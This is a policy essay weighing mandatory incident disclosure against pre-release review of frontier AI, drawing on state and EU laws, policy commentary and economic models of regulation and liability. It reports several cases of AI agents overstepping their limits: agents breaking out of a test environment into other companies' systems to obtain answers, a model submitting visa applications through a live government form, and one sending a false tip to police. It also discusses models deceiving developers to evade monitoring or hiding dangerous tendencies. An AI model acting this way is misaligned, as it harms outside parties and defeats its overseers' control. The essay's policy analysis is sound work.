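# Mandatory Incident Disclosure and Pre-Release Review of Frontier AI: Which Produces More Safety

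## What incident disclosure and pre-release review require

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government that wants to limit the dangers of those models has two main tools. It can require developers to report what goes wrong, which is incident disclosure, or it can have someone outside the company examine a model before its public release, which is pre-release review. A government can use both, and most of the practical dispute is about how much of each to use.

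California has already faced this choice. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill the legislature had passed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. He then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In September 2025 he signed a narrower law based on publication and reporting. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may entrench bad policy but waiting too long may leave people exposed. In their account, a reporting law produces evidence in the meantime.

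In November 2026 Newsom's administration proposed going further. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) lists the proposals, which include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, so California's legislators will soon have to decide whether the next round of regulation should focus mainly on reporting failures or on looking for them beforehand.

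### Incident disclosure

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure of its safeguards, caused harm or crossed a boundary its operators had set. Incident disclosure is a duty to report such events after they happen.

The effects of a disclosure rule depend on who receives the report. A regulator can respond, investigate and compare one company's failures with another's, usually in confidence. Affected parties, such as a firm whose servers an AI agent has entered, need notice more urgently because they have to close the security hole and find out what the agent took. Publication reaches everybody else, including customers, investors, rival developers and independent researchers. A law can require any of these kinds of disclosure without the others, and each gives developers different incentives. Publicity can drive away a developer's customers, so it gives the developer a stronger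 reason than confidential reporting does both to prevent incidents and to keep quiet about them.

Laws also differ on whether developers must report near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not. Suppose an engineer notices an open route from a test environment to the internet and closes it an hour before an AI agent would have found it. Nobody is harmed, and nobody outside the company can know it happened, so a duty limited to incidents would not cover it. Including near misses provides information about weak safeguards before they fail, but it requires a workable definition of "could have" and relies heavily on the developer's candour. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 that makes the same distinction between incidents and near misses.

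### Pre-release review

Pre-release review means that someone outside the developer examines a model before the developer offers it to the public. It comes in several strengths.

The weakest form of pre-release review is voluntary testing. The developer invites an outside body in, decides what to show it, and may release the model regardless of the results. Company pledges are about as weak. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits.

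Under a mandatory outside audit, an independent examiner must review the developer but cannot block a release. Illinois has the clearest example. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit Illinois's most notable addition to the model it shares with California and New York. The state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and reports any significant departure from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

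This annual audit is not quite pre-release review, because developers can release models without waiting for it. It checks whether the company has complied with its transparency duties and its own published safety framework. A developer could release a model the week after one audit and have it on the market for most of a year before the next. California's two audit laws of 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, are broadly similar. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as a state-recognised auditing framework that includes independent verification organisations.

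A stricter rule would require outside testing of each new model before release, still without a veto. The reviewer's findings would reach the developer, and perhaps the regulator, before the developer decided whether to release the model.

The strongest form of pre-release review is approval, which makes release unlawful until the reviewer consents. Most countries regulate medicines this way. Neither California's SB 53 nor the Illinois text contains a similar requirement. The Senate-passed Illinois text bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but that statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, and the agency that receives it does not judge the model. The emergency shutdown power in Newsom's recommendations also differs from approval, because officials could use it on a model already in service.

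When large developers release a model, SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk and to state how far third-party evaluators took part. SB 53 allows the release even if no third-party evaluators took part.

The instruments also differ in timing, since review is tied to a model's release and disclosure to an incident, whenever it occurs. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A review tied to deployment would come after months of internal use, which is the developer's own use of the model, including in training and testing. California's reporting duty is not limited to deployed models, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Newsom's proposal for testing at "all stages" would narrow the difference, though "pre-release" would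 then describe the reviews only loosely.

### The reporting duties now on the books

Three American states and the European Union have disclosure laws aimed at the most capable models.

| Law | Status | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
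| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |

California also sets a shorter, 24-hour deadline for telling a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms that Illinois has the same rule. The two states' ordinary deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In the Senate-passed Illinois text, it starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company cannot put off the deadline by waiting for certainty.

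New York has amended its RAISE Act enough that early descriptions of it are misleading. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The amendments define large developers by California's revenue test instead of by computing power. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so that a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million and a repeat violation at most $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They kept the 72-hour deadline, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the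 broad rulemaking authority that New York also gave its Department of Financial Services. That authority may matter more than the deadline, because rules are easier to revise than statutes. Illinois followed with its own law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

All three states require reports of a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three define the term identically. The enacted California text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has four categories:

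1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

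The first three require actual harm. The second has the highest threshold, because these laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also have done one of the following: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

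Oddly, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Likewise, if a model escaped its developer's control and did $900 million of damage to other companies' property without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model's conduct also fitted the fourth category.

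That fourth category is the only one that covers events without harm, so it is the closest these laws come to covering near misses. It is also the hardest to apply. An event must meet every element at once, and Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the event points to greater danger, without the kind of inquiry that a report is supposed to trigger. The evidence so far seems to support their objection. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that California officials said the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not meet the reporting threshold. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta could find no AI breakout that had clearly met it.

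Every frontier developer must report incidents. California defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The Illinois text has the same structure, with a penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. Smaller frontier developers must therefore report incidents but face no fine under these provisions if they don't.

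Developers report incidents confidentially to a regulator and have to give little detail. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. New York requires the same information, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but its Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, beginning in January 2027. Neither the California law nor the Illinois text requires a developer to tell the victim.

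The European duty covers a broader list of harms, but it too applies only once harm has occurred. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track "serious incidents" and report them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Fischer and Presta summarise the definition as covering death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. There is no 50-person threshold, so a single death is enough. A cyberattack that exposes little and breaks nothing, however, may fall outside the definition. European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. OpenAI did notify the AI Office about Hugging Face, and the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, so a regulator can act even when the duty is disputed.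 According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the European regime does not require an independent investigation of incidents.

### The federal position in the United States

Congress has passed no general law requiring AI companies to disclose dangerous incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews the existing federal and state rules that might apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal statutes add duties in sectors such as healthcare and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its systems are. These rules protect investors, consumers or people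 whose data has leaked. A developer whose model behaves alarmingly in testing, with no data breach and no effect on investors, may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly.

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new task force on AI, said that all AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation. It was responding to Anthropic, which had told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a live government form. The Force's statement specified neither an enforcement mechanism nor a penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force as telling developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be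 tolerated".

The demand appears to have little legal force. A task force's statement is neither a statute nor a regulation, and neither Aydogan nor Hoefer mentions any statute behind this one. Hoefer reports that the Force held its first formal meeting some days later, and only then put Emil Michael, a Defense Department official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. Fischer and Presta, writing seven weeks after the demand, still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. A developer that ignored the Force would risk political retaliation or closer attention from agencies with other powers. That risk puts real pressure on companies that want government contracts and goodwill, but it depends on the attitude of one administration.

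Voluntary federal guidance could acquire legal force through one route, California's SB 53. The law allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer may then choose to comply with the federal standard instead, and failing to meet it after making that choice violates California law.

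### What "more safety" could mean

Whether disclosure or review produces more safety depends partly on what one counts. The number of incidents is the obvious measure, but a disclosure law changes both how many incidents occur and what share of them companies report. Suppose 100 incidents occur in a year and companies report 20 of them. If a new law cuts the number of incidents to 60 and raises the share reported to 70 percent, the official count rises from 20 to 42, and the law appears to have failed even though there were fewer incidents.

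Total harm is a better measure, since it gives a leaked customer list less weight than a disabled hospital, but it is also much more sensitive to rare events. Suppose one hypothetical policy prevents 100 ordinary incidents a year at $5 million each, saving $500 million. Another prevents none of those but lowers the yearly chance of a major disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The second policy does more good on average only if the disaster would cost more than $100 billion. Two people who agree on what each policy does could therefore still rank them differently if they disagree about how much the disaster would cost.

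Another measure of safety is the probability of unrecoverable harm, meaning harm so large or permanent that learning from its first occurrence comes too late. People who think advanced AI could cause such harm will care most about lowering that probability, and may accept many ordinary incidents in exchange. This measure is the hardest to use because no such catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't compare counts before and after a change in the law, as they can with plane crashes and drug injuries. Any claim that an instrument lowers this risk has to rest on argument, or on an assumption that smaller failures resemble the large one closely enough to give warning of it.

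The comparison also depends on the starting point. Legislators start from the laws above and whatever developers already do voluntarily, so the useful question for them is which instrument would add more safety. Asking which is better alone assumes a country that has neither.

The policy that would prevent more harm on its own can differ from the one that would add more to what is already in place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that full review alone would prevent 40 of every 100 harms and full disclosure alone would prevent 30. If voluntary testing already prevents 30 of the 40, making review compulsory would prevent only ten more. If almost no incident meets the threshold in an existing disclosure law, full disclosure could still prevent most of its 30. Different numbers could just as easily favor review. Some developers already publish detailed accounts of their incidents, as OpenAI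 did after the Hugging Face incident, and the more they volunteer, the less a legal duty adds. The gains from the two policies also can't simply be added together, because reviewers can use incident reports to decide what to test for, and a regulator who has seen a model's test results can better judge what is surprising in its first incident report.

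## The argument for disclosure over review, and the replies

People who prefer incident disclosure to pre-release review tend to argue by attacking review. That leaves much of the case unmade, since a government that gives up on review doesn't automatically get a working system of disclosure in its place. Spelled out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Harmful behaviour depends on tasks, tools and settings that no test can list in advance.
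2. Real events reveal that behaviour.
3. Review is slow, open to political pressure, and easier for established companies to bear than for new ones.
4. Early failures are small enough to learn from.
5. Developers notice their failures and report them truthfully.
6. Someone acts on the reports.

If all six are true, a government that compels reports will learn about dangers that reviewers would have missed, at lower cost and early enough to act. But the argument concludes that disclosure is better than review, and tests that miss most dangers might still catch the few that matter most. Economists have modelled this trade-off formally.

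### Who supplies which premise

Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, makes the fullest case that testing cannot foresee how AI systems will behave in use. Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who has co-founded several technology companies, argues that a regulator relying on tests would have to anticipate every harmful task a user might set, every tool the system might use and every context it might work in. Some of those tools won't exist yet when the regulator certifies the system. He proposes regulating AI the way governments regulate people, by assigning responsibility for harmful conduct. But he would keep testing before release as a "baseline", and most of his proposal concerns continuous, independent assessment of systems in use. He treats incident disclosure only as something to encourage through safe harbours, which limit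 penalties for companies that report promptly and candidly.

In May 2026, the White House was considering an order that might have required government approval of new models. Anthropic had recently withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Two articles from that month object to requiring approval. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that approval would be slow and would make technical judgements political. He would rather Congress increased funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models by agreement with their developers. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Lyons (2026) adds that the cost of approval would protect large companies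 from new competitors. Lyons would rely on companies to police themselves and on lawsuits when they fail. Neither author argues for compulsory reporting, and a reader could agree with both and still oppose it.

Satya Thallam comes closest to arguing for disclosure over review. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026), he attributes the recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime. Two years earlier, he worked on *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a milder version of the idea, a voluntary national hub for reporting AI failures and security breaches to the federal government.

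None of these authors argues that early failures will be small. Lyons comes closest to assuming it, since he expects industry standards to emerge from lawsuits over harms that have already happened. Most discussion of the premises that reports will be candid and that officials will follow up comes from people who think current reporting laws ensure neither.

The most prominent advocate of approval is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that transparency laws had been right for 2025 but were no longer enough. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a computing threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can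 ground an aircraft. He also wants developers to report safety incidents in those areas promptly. Amodei and Stoica therefore agree more than their headlines suggest, since both would test models before release and monitor them afterwards. They differ mainly on how far testing can be relied on.

### Dangers that nobody can list in advance

Lyons puts the problem in terms of risk and uncertainty. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so researchers can bound and measure its dangers, however complicated they are. A language model's behaviour emerges from billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of inputs. Even developers with full access to their models haven't managed to stop them from confidently stating falsehoods. Lyons concludes that a government certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security", although he grants that certification could reduce some risks.

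That concession matters because a reviewer may only need to find out whether a model can do a few specific and very dangerous things. If testers discover that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, they don't need to predict who will ask for that help, or with what tools, to know that releasing the model without safeguards would be reckless. Stoica's argument does show that no test can prove a model safe, since testers may fail to draw out a dangerous ability, or a tool invented next year may supply what the model lacked. That is a good reason to distrust a clean result, but not to dismiss evidence that a model is dangerous.

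His analogy has a similar weakness. He writes that everyone is capable of crime, yet nobody imprisons the whole population as a precaution. But postponing a product is much milder than prison, and governments do examine people before letting them drive or practise medicine. Stoica himself cites both as examples of combining baseline qualifications with rules about outcomes. A developer can also run many copies of one model at once, so a single undetected flaw can do far more damage than a single dishonest person.

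The difficulty of listing dangers also affects disclosure, though its supporters rarely mention this. To write a reporting law, legislators must decide in advance which events companies have to report. They will struggle to do that if experts can't foresee harmful behaviour well enough to test for it.

In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability when they broke out of the test environment and into another company's systems to get the answers. Arnold and Llerena examine the only category of California's reporting duty that could have applied, which covers a model deceiving its developer. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means available to solve the task. The law's exception for tests meant to provoke deception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had set out to measure hacking skill.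 The hardest thing to show was that the intrusion had "materially increased" catastrophic risk, since it caused limited financial damage and no injuries. The agents' misbehaviour was somewhat different from the kind the drafters had described.

A legislature can write a more open-ended trigger. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. Hoefer explains that the federal guidance of October 2026 counts an event as a control incident when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's own limits, even if nobody outside the company is affected. An outsider tricking the agent into misbehaving doesn't count.

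The most flexible proposal comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would require each developer to write a "national security case" before public deployment, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident. If a developer has claimed that its model can't help a technically skilled non-specialist exploit software vulnerabilities, it must report evidence that the model has done so to the government within 24 hours. This definition can cover events that legislators did not foresee. But it works only if the developer has assessed the model before release, so a country that adopted it would take on part of the work of pre-release review.

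Disclosure still has one advantage over review, which is that a vague rule does less harm. An overly broad reporting duty usually leads only to some unnecessary paperwork, while an equally vague approval standard would let officials block almost any model. Amodei knows the problem of rigid standards from Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list, requirements of little value can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to legislate for, but his proposal limits the government's blocking power to four named areas, so it wouldn't cover any other kind of danger.

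### What real events teach

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that making AI safe requires experience with it. "You cannot purely think your way to safety," he writes, any more than someone could have invented the whole field of cybersecurity when software was new. His example is Fable, a model that Anthropic released with very tight restrictions. Ball thinks the caution was probably sensible, but that Anthropic needed large numbers of real users to learn which restrictions it could safely relax.

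Hoefer argues that a body of incident reports would show which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards catch the failures. The reports could also show which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. Ordinary usage data can't provide this information.

The 2026 incidents partly support this. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Anthropic's discovery of failures it had missed was a direct benefit of OpenAI's public disclosure. A confidential report to a state agency might not have had the same effect.

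Thallam's diagnosis is harder to reconcile with the argument for disclosure. If established cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures, developers did not need an incident to learn how to avoid them. An inspector who checked the test environments against those standards beforehand might have prevented the break-ins. Reporting would still help by showing that developers were ignoring known precautions, but on Thallam's account the failures support inspection at least as strongly as they support mandatory reporting.

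### Delay, politics and competition

Castro contrasts model development cycles, which often take months, with safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. An AI agency might become that slow, but the comparison doesn't establish how long its reviews would take, since a law could give reviewers a deadline and limit them to a few dangerous capabilities. Even a short delay is expensive, though. Ball points out that developers recoup a significant share of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

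That same commercial pressure is also an argument for approval. A developer that finds a serious problem just before release has a strong reason to go ahead anyway, because a less careful rival may take its customers if it waits. Supporters of mandatory audits argue that only a rule binding every leading developer removes this disadvantage. A duty to report incidents doesn't remove it, because the company still decides whether to release. Lyons replies that Anthropic withheld Mythos without any government mandate. That is a fair example, but one company's restraint over one model is weak evidence of what its rivals would do under more pressure.

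The political objection has better evidence behind it. Castro warns that officials could use approval to punish a company they were quarrelling with, and cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. By June 2026, Ball was describing a nominally voluntary federal testing programme as licensing in practice. He writes that the administration had revoked public access to Fable and that nobody knew what standard a developer had to meet. Published criteria would solve part of this problem. Amodei asks for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but his essay doesn't say what form it would take. Disclosure is also open to political abuse, because a hostile administration could use a company's candid reports against it.

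Lyons's worry about competition applies to Amodei, who runs one of the companies that could most easily afford an approval process. Lyons also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. A high computing threshold would exempt most startups, since any company above it already spends enormous sums on training. But Ball expects the computing power needed for any given capability to fall sharply within 6 to 18 months. A fixed threshold would then miss dangerous models, and lowering it would bring in smaller companies.

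Most of this argument concerns cost and fairness, which matter but don't show that disclosure prevents more harm. Its link to safety is indirect. Review can delay tools that defenders need, and Castro argues that domestic restrictions would achieve little while open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) remain available from abroad. If those models trail the American ones, however, holding back a dangerous release could still give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. Disclosure has a similar limit, because American reporting duties are hard to apply to foreign developers.

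### Failures too large to learn from

Disclosure lets people learn from one accident before the next. If the first accident is unrecoverable, disclosure can help only if a smaller failure precedes it, the developer notices and reports that failure, and someone understands the warning in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smaller failures precede 80 percent of such disasters, developers notice and report 60 percent of those failures, and governments act in time on half of the reports. Even if those actions always worked, disclosure would prevent only 24 percent of the disasters.

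How often a warning comes first probably depends on the danger. Break-ins by AI agents vary widely in size, and the ones in 2026 gave governments several chances to learn before anything disastrous happened. Biological weapons seem likely to offer far fewer chances. Amodei notes that attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders and that the damage could be far greater. A failed attempt might also leave nothing that the model's developer would recognise as an incident. A model that concealed a dangerous tendency until it could act on it successfully would be worse still, since it would produce no small failures to report.

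Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes a legal version of this objection, arguing that California relies too heavily on disclosure for a technology that its own law treats as potentially catastrophic. It contrasts this with nuclear regulation, which requires safety committees and quality assurance programmes intended to prevent meltdowns. But nuclear regulation also requires reporting, and Ortega uses the industry as a model for AI incident reporting while citing a 1975 American estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,000 people soon afterwards and up to 60,000 through cancer. So regulators can consider an industry capable of mass death and still find reports of its smaller failures useful.

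The objection rules out relying on disclosure alone, but it doesn't automatically favour pre-release review. A reviewer can stop an unrecoverable harm only by testing for the right danger, with a test that works, before the harm occurs. Review may meet those conditions reasonably well for biological weapons, but not for a danger nobody has thought of, or for a model that escapes during training, before the review. Amodei treats his aircraft-style system as suited to the present stage, and expects to need stronger measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Millar (2026) reports in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that by September Amodei was calling for developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models.

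### Whether companies report and anyone responds

Freedman and Hadfield object that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is a very strong objection to voluntary disclosure. A legal duty would remove the choice, at least on paper, but it can't make a company notice what its models have done. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected it in late September and that the police heard about it in early October. A 72-hour deadline that started on discovery would not have made Anthropic detect the tip any sooner.

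Penalties for silence also work only if companies might get caught. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole event secret. A near miss has no outside victim to detect it. Candor can also hurt a company, because a plaintiff or prosecutor may learn from its report exactly what it knew and when. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information currently attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

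Sometimes the developer can't detect an incident at all. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Once someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, its developer generally can't see what it does or take it back. For these models, review before release may be the last point at which anyone can intervene, which is a considerable argument in its favour.

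Disclosure also raises the question of what happens to a report. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting to a state agency with little authority brings the burden of disclosure without most of the benefit. GovAI would require developers to plan how they will fix a failure and to have someone check that they do.

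Some responses would need stronger powers. Ortega would let a government agency order every relevant developer to adopt improvements after an incident at one of them. According to CFO Dive, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would allow the Commerce Department to suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Someone who opposes approval because officials might abuse the power to stop a release should have similar worries about the power to suspend a model. But without any such power, a regulator could receive an accurate warning about a dangerous model and be unable to do much about it.

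### Auditing the company

Ball would regulate mainly the developer rather than the individual model. Independent auditors would check whether a company follows its own published safety framework and how it governs its internal use of AI to build better AI. The government would license the auditors, who could pay higher salaries and move faster than a public agency. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could encourage it by offering certified companies protection from liability or by buying only from them.

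Several of his reasons concern weaknesses in pre-release review. Developers produce many models, and future ones may change weekly or continuously as they learn, so a reviewer might have no finished product to examine. Compute thresholds go out of date. Some of the most serious risks may come from models a company uses internally, and from management decisions that no test of a model would reveal. An auditor who was regularly inside the company might also find incidents its staff had missed or kept quiet about.

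Freedman and Hadfield support a similar system of independent verification organisations, which the FRONTIER Act would license. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, and Ball is affiliated with it, so their endorsements are not entirely separate. Ball would have the verifiers begin by checking that companies follow their own plans, while Freedman and Hadfield want them to judge whether those plans keep catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds, a harder and more valuable task.

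Ball accepts the criticism that a company could follow a bad framework perfectly and pass its audit. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent one, that the leading developers are currently best placed to try, and that auditors could develop common standards after a few years of examining several companies. That may well be the most realistic way to build expertise. But Ball also says there is not much time, and a model capable of unrecoverable harm could arrive before the auditors know what to look for.

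## Economic models of checking before release and reporting after harm

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1980s. Their best-known models compare safety regulation, which sets rules before anyone gets hurt, with liability, which makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. Pre-release review is a kind of safety regulation, but incident disclosure differs from liability because a company can report an incident without paying anyone, or pay damages in a confidential settlement. Only some of what these models show about liability therefore applies to disclosure. Other models deal with reporting directly and focus largely on why companies might avoid it.

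### Regulation and liability

The standard treatment, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concluded that neither liability nor safety regulation is always better and that using both generally helps.

Each company in the model can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. Each company knows how much harm its own accident would do, but the regulator knows only how that harm varies across companies. Ideally, every company would spend on care until another dollar reduced expected harm by only a dollar.

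Neither safety standards nor liability leads every company to take the level of care that suits its own risk. A regulator that can't tell the companies apart must set one standard for all of them to meet before operating. The best single standard suits a company of average danger, so it demands too much care from safer companies and too little from more dangerous ones. Under liability, each company adjusts its care to its own risk but still takes too little, because victims may never sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to its source, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. In Shavell's notation, a company that would do harm *h*, owns assets *y* and expects a lawsuit with probability *q* behaves as if the harm were only *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

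Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets, its model could do $100 billion of damage, and there is an even chance that the victims would sue. The developer would take the care appropriate to a $5 billion accident. If a disclosure law told every victim where the harm came from, and they all sued, that figure would double to $10 billion, which is still only a tenth of the real damage.

Regulation therefore does better when lawsuits are unlikely, when companies could do far more harm than they could pay for, or when companies are similar enough for one standard to suit them all. Otherwise liability does better. Unless the threat of a lawsuit is very weak, combining the two works better than regulation alone, because the standard sets a minimum and liability pushes the more dangerous companies above it. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would without liability. In a companion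 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell adds administrative costs to the comparison and concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a different reason to combine regulation with liability. They set aside the possibility that a company goes bankrupt or is never sued, and looked at negligence, under which a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. The company must choose its precautions without knowing how much care the court will require. If it is only slightly unsure, a little more care greatly reduces its chance of losing in court, so it takes too much. It takes too little when it is very unsure, because a little more care would barely change that chance. Kolstad and colleagues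 give genetic engineering as an example of a technology new enough to leave companies very unsure.

A minimum safety standard makes companies take more care because they know that no court will accept less. This helps if they would otherwise take too little care, but does harm if they already take too much. When a standard helps, the best one is again below the ideal level of care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

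The model also assumes that everyone knows exactly what the standard requires and that the agency always enforces it. These are strong assumptions for frontier AI, where, as Ball concedes, nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety framework. But Kolstad and colleagues also suggest relying on regulation alone when people suspect a harm could be catastrophic but it is so new that its victims and consequences are unclear. A successful lawsuit is then very unlikely, so liability provides little incentive.

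Disclosure can make lawsuits more likely, but only if the information reaches the victims, which California's confidential reports to a state agency wouldn't. Disclosure also can't make a company able to pay for a disaster. It can reduce the regulator's ignorance, which is the weakness of regulation in Shavell's model. A regulator that learned from reports which developers were more dangerous could set stricter rules for them instead of one standard for all. Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the risk that companies don't, and can use its standard to correct their underestimates. Reports from every developer could give a regulator that kind of knowledge.

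### Getting a company to report itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large a penalty offenders will accept when they confess. In the model, people choose whether to do something harmful. An authority investigates some of those who haven't confessed and penalises any offenders it finds. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller penalty and avoids investigation. An offender will confess only if that smaller penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the full penalty is $1 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, offenders will confess only if the penalty for doing so is at most $100,000.

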